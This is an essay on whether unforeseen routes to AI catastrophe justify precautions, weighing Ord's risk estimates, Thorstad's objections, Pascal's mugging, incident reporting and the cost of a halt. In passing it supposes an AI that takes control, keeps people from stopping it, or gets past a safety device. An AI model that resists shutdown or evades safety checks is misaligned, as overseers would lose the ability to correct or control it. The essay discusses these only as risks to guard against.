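The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the danger from things nobody has thought of in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He gave unforeseen dangers of human origin a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) in the next 100 years, the same as engineered pandemics. He gave misaligned AI 1 in 10, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each (figures reproduced in Dickens 2020, *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*). According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he warned readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective or precise, and meant them to show only the right order of magnitude.

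Ord lists AI separately, so his 1 in 30 doesn't cover unforeseen routes from AI, but his reasoning might apply to them too. He imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the threats to humanity over the next hundred years. They would have missed nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered fission until 1938, and also engineered pandemics and AI.

This is a good reason to think our own list is incomplete, but a weaker reason to think the missing items are deadly, because none of the dangers that the scientists of 1930 would have missed has ended civilisation so far.

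Nuclear winter is a better example for anyone who wants to take an unnamed route seriously. People worried from 1945 that nuclear weapons could end the world, but scientists didn't describe how smoke from burning cities might chill the planet until 1982 and 1983. Dickens reports that Ord thinks it wasn't misguided to worry before anybody had found the mechanism. But the people who worried in 1945 had seen what one bomb did to Hiroshima, and they knew that governments could build more. The equivalent for AI would be evidence of what the systems can do.

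Dickens noticed that Ord's estimates tend to be larger for more recently discovered dangers. Perhaps new technology does create worse dangers, in which case the worst may be ones we haven't discovered. Or perhaps we overestimate any danger we don't understand, and lower the estimate as we learn more. Ord says asteroids might seem a very plausible way to go extinct until you consider that humanity has lasted 2,000 centuries without such a collision. Dickens doesn't find the second explanation compelling, but he is no more than 50 per cent confident in his overall argument.

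Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel says that many dangers at first seem to have perhaps a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and he thinks that about nine times in ten a clearer understanding would make us less worried. We can get that understanding for climate change, which has tested models and a long historical record, but not yet for misaligned AI. He concludes that people may worry most about AI largely because it is so hard to analyse.

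He doesn't think this makes the worry irrational. Suppose there are ten such dangers, and a full understanding would show that nine are harmless and one is certain to kill us. Until we have that understanding, each has a 10 per cent chance of being the deadly one. We can expect any particular danger to turn out harmless and still be right to give it a 10 per cent chance for now. The calculation assumes that 10 per cent was a sensible place to start, which is what people dispute. Garfinkel says some people seem to start near 50 per cent, while he starts low and needs convincing.

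There is even less evidence to settle the starting point for unforeseen dangers. A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, which Dickens also quotes, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unknown consequences" at 0.1 per cent in 100 years. Ord's figure is about 33 times as high. Dickens tried to list all the ways humanity might end and gave up after about a dozen categories, such as molecules that jam the machinery of our cells. The categories were too vague for him to judge how likely any of them was.

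### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that people who warn of existential risks too often assign large probabilities to dangers without arguing for those probabilities. He examines Ord's case for a 1 in 30 chance of catastrophe from engineered pandemics in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad 2023). He finds familiar facts about laboratory leaks and the Soviet weapons programme, but almost nothing to show that anyone could make a pathogen capable of ending civilisation. He objects that at the crucial point Ord asks what will happen when groups that want mass destruction can create a pandemic, instead of giving an argument.

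One reader answered that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than it is now, and that there can't yet be empirical evidence about 2085. That is true, but the lack of evidence applies equally to a claim that it will be harmless. The reply explains why the evidence is missing but doesn't support the 1 in 30 figure.

Thorstad makes a more general criticism in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism. He describes what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone makes a bold claim about the future, a critic says there is little evidence for it, and the first person replies that even a 1 per cent chance of something so important should decide what we do. Thorstad objects that 1 per cent is a high probability to assume by default. People could make countless bold claims about the far future, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because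 they can't all be true. As an example, he invents a future in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and says he would give it a probability below 10^−100.

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher Thorstad had criticized, replied that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default and make everyone else argue against it. He also pointed out that you may think your house won't burn down and still buy insurance.

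Thorstad's point about competing claims is strong against specific claims, such as the prediction that risk is very high this century, will soon fall at least ten-thousandfold, and will then stay low for a million years. All three parts of that prediction have to be true. His point is much weaker against the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe by *some* route, because that claim is true if any one of many possible routes leads to catastrophe. But he is right that a person who makes the broader claim still needs evidence for it, and that being unable to name the route isn't evidence.

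### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a safety measure costs C and would remove a share r of the risk of a catastrophe. If p is the chance of the catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause, the measure is worth its cost on average when

p × r × L > C

The trouble is that L can be enormous. If 10^30 people might live in the future, as some philosophers suggest, then a one in 10^15 chance of saving them all is worth 10^15 lives on average, over 100,000 times the present population of the world. Almost any sacrifice would then be worthwhile for almost any chance of preventing extinction, including extinction by a route that nobody can describe.

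Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote a dialogue about it. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring him something better the next day. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a tiny chance of it is worth more than the wallet. This reasoning is clearly flawed, but philosophers disagree about what the flaw is.

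One solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Reflective Altruism mentions proposals including one in a million, from the mathematician Émile Borel, and 5 × 10^−16, from the philosopher Bradley Monton. Ng's figure of one in ten million lies between them, so we would ignore the risk of extinction from AI under Borel's threshold but count it under Monton's. People do take one-in-a-million risks seriously in ordinary life. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill say that is roughly the chance of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and wearing a helmet on such a ride isn't considered fanatical.

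Another solution is to consider unnamed benefits alongside unnamed harms. A powerful AI might kill us in a way nobody has thought of, but it might also save us from a plague or a war in such a way. Pascal's wager has the same problem, since a god who rewards belief is no better supported than one who punishes it. Anyone who counts unnamed harms but not unnamed benefits has to explain why.

Most people who worry about AI don't rely on tiny probabilities, so Pascal's mugging doesn't describe their view fairly. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent can justify precautions by the eight billion people alive now, without counting 10^30 future people. But someone who starts at 10 per cent and answers each objection by saying that even a one-in-a-million chance would justify precautions is making the mugger's argument.

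### Worst-case thinking

In a 2010 essay, "Worst-Case Thinking", the security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the related habit of imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He objected that this considers only half of the costs and benefits, and that it makes anyone who proposes an action prove that the worst outcome can't happen. It can also support either side of any argument. For example, a nuclear power station might melt down if we build it, but if we don't, we might run out of electricity and society might collapse.

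His criticism applies to some arguments for stopping AI, but he does think the subject deserves attention. He signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, then explained that he didn't think AI would cause human extinction. He thought it was a risk of the same sort as the other two, worth taking seriously but not worth panicking over. So someone can reject worst-case thinking and still want precautions.

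### Making imagination routine

Some institutions have tried to prepare for dangers nobody has listed. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed them partly on a failure of imagination. In its 2004 report, the commission noted that bureaucracies aren't usually known for imagination and recommended finding a way to make imagination routine. It described the method analysts had developed after Pearl Harbor. They would think of ways an enemy might launch a surprise attack, identify the signs of each, collect intelligence on those signs, and prepare defences against the most dangerous attacks.

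The commission also found that a few officials had imagined such an attack. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. He told the commission that the idea came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from the intelligence agencies. Describing a route achieved little because nobody followed up on it.

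The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a similar task. Signatories agree to assess four dangers from their most advanced models: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to look for other risks that could affect society as a whole, and to write scenarios for the ones they identify. The code therefore makes developers, rather than their critics, responsible for looking for routes to catastrophe, although developers would rather not find any, which weakens the search.

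The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, on weak evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be too late. One way to ease the dilemma is to agree in advance what evidence would trigger which measure, so that nobody has to settle the whole argument first.

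In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that "unknown unknowns" exist, but point out that governments have to set priorities and don't spend much time on alien invasions. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, which means making society better at absorbing and recovering from many kinds of harm. They prefer this to restricting powerful AI to a few companies, which they think would create single points of failure. Resilience is sensible when we don't know what will go wrong, because a hospital with its own generator can cope with a blackout whatever the cause. It helps less against an AI that has already taken control, since that AI could interfere with the recovery.

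### What can be done without a route

Some precautions do require someone to name a route. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to make a dangerous sequence only if it can recognise one. (Thorstad reports Ord's figure that companies screen about 80 per cent of orders.) RAND's researchers identified the gases that worried them, so governments can restrict those gases.

Other precautions work for routes nobody has described. Monitoring can reveal that AI agents are doing something strange before anyone understands why. If companies have to report incidents, they can learn from each other's failures. Being able to stop a system is useful whatever it is doing, provided the system can't prevent people from stopping it. All of these precautions still require some imagination, because somebody has to decide what counts as strange, and whoever designs the off switch has to think of the ways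 it might fail.

Incident reporting may also answer an odd worry that Cappelen and colleagues raise about safety research. They imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They suggest that campaigners should use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban, though they don't conclude that we should let accidents happen. They also suggest that people who favour this approach may prefer to make companies pay for harm afterwards rather than license models beforehand. But after a large enough accident, no court would be left to hear the claim. It would be better to make companies report the near miss of 2030, which would warn the public without the loss of a city.

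### How much is it worth paying?

Vermeer couldn't rule out extinction by AI, but he rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution. He says a shutdown would make sense only if people didn't care much about the benefits of AI, and they do. He doesn't think we should give those up to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". He does support having fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics, and research on AI safety.

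He overstates his reason a little. Someone might care a lot about the benefits and still want to stop, if she thought the risk was high enough or that a halt would only delay most of the benefits. But he is right that what we give up by taking a precaution affects how much evidence we should demand for it.

We can see how much by rearranging the earlier formula. A precaution is worth its cost if

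p > C / (r × L)

Suppose we value the loss from a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, or several years of the world's economic output. This figure and the costs and effects below are invented to show how the threshold changes.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $1 billion | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Independent testing and some delays | $100 billion | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
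| A long halt to AI development | $50 trillion | 50% | 1 in 10 |

Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent should support the first two precautions and oppose the halt. Someone who puts it at 20 per cent should support the halt as well. Someone who agrees with Ng's one in ten million should reject all three if extinction is the only harm these precautions prevent.

As Vermeer says, the practices that reduce the risk of extinction also reduce lesser but more certain harms. A sceptic who doesn't believe in any route to catastrophe can still want companies to report incidents because of fraud or hacking.

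Warnings about AI catastrophe may do political harm as well as cost money. In *David Thorstad*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad said that lobbying about extinction had provoked a backlash against AI regulation in general, and that deepfake pornography, AI fraud and military AI had gone without the rules they needed. He mentioned a California bill that had failed. If he is right, warning of a catastrophe without naming a route to it does harm even when nobody acts on the warning. But California passed a narrower law in 2025 that requires large developers to report serious safety incidents, so the backlash hasn't prevented every measure of this kind.

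A halt is by far the most burdensome measure in the table, and the one where it is most reasonable to demand a convincing route to catastrophe. Preparing for a possible halt is much less burdensome. It involves steps such as knowing where the largest data centres are, agreeing who may order a shutdown, and testing that the order would work. Someone who shares Vermeer's objection to stopping AI now could support these preparations in case the evidence changes.
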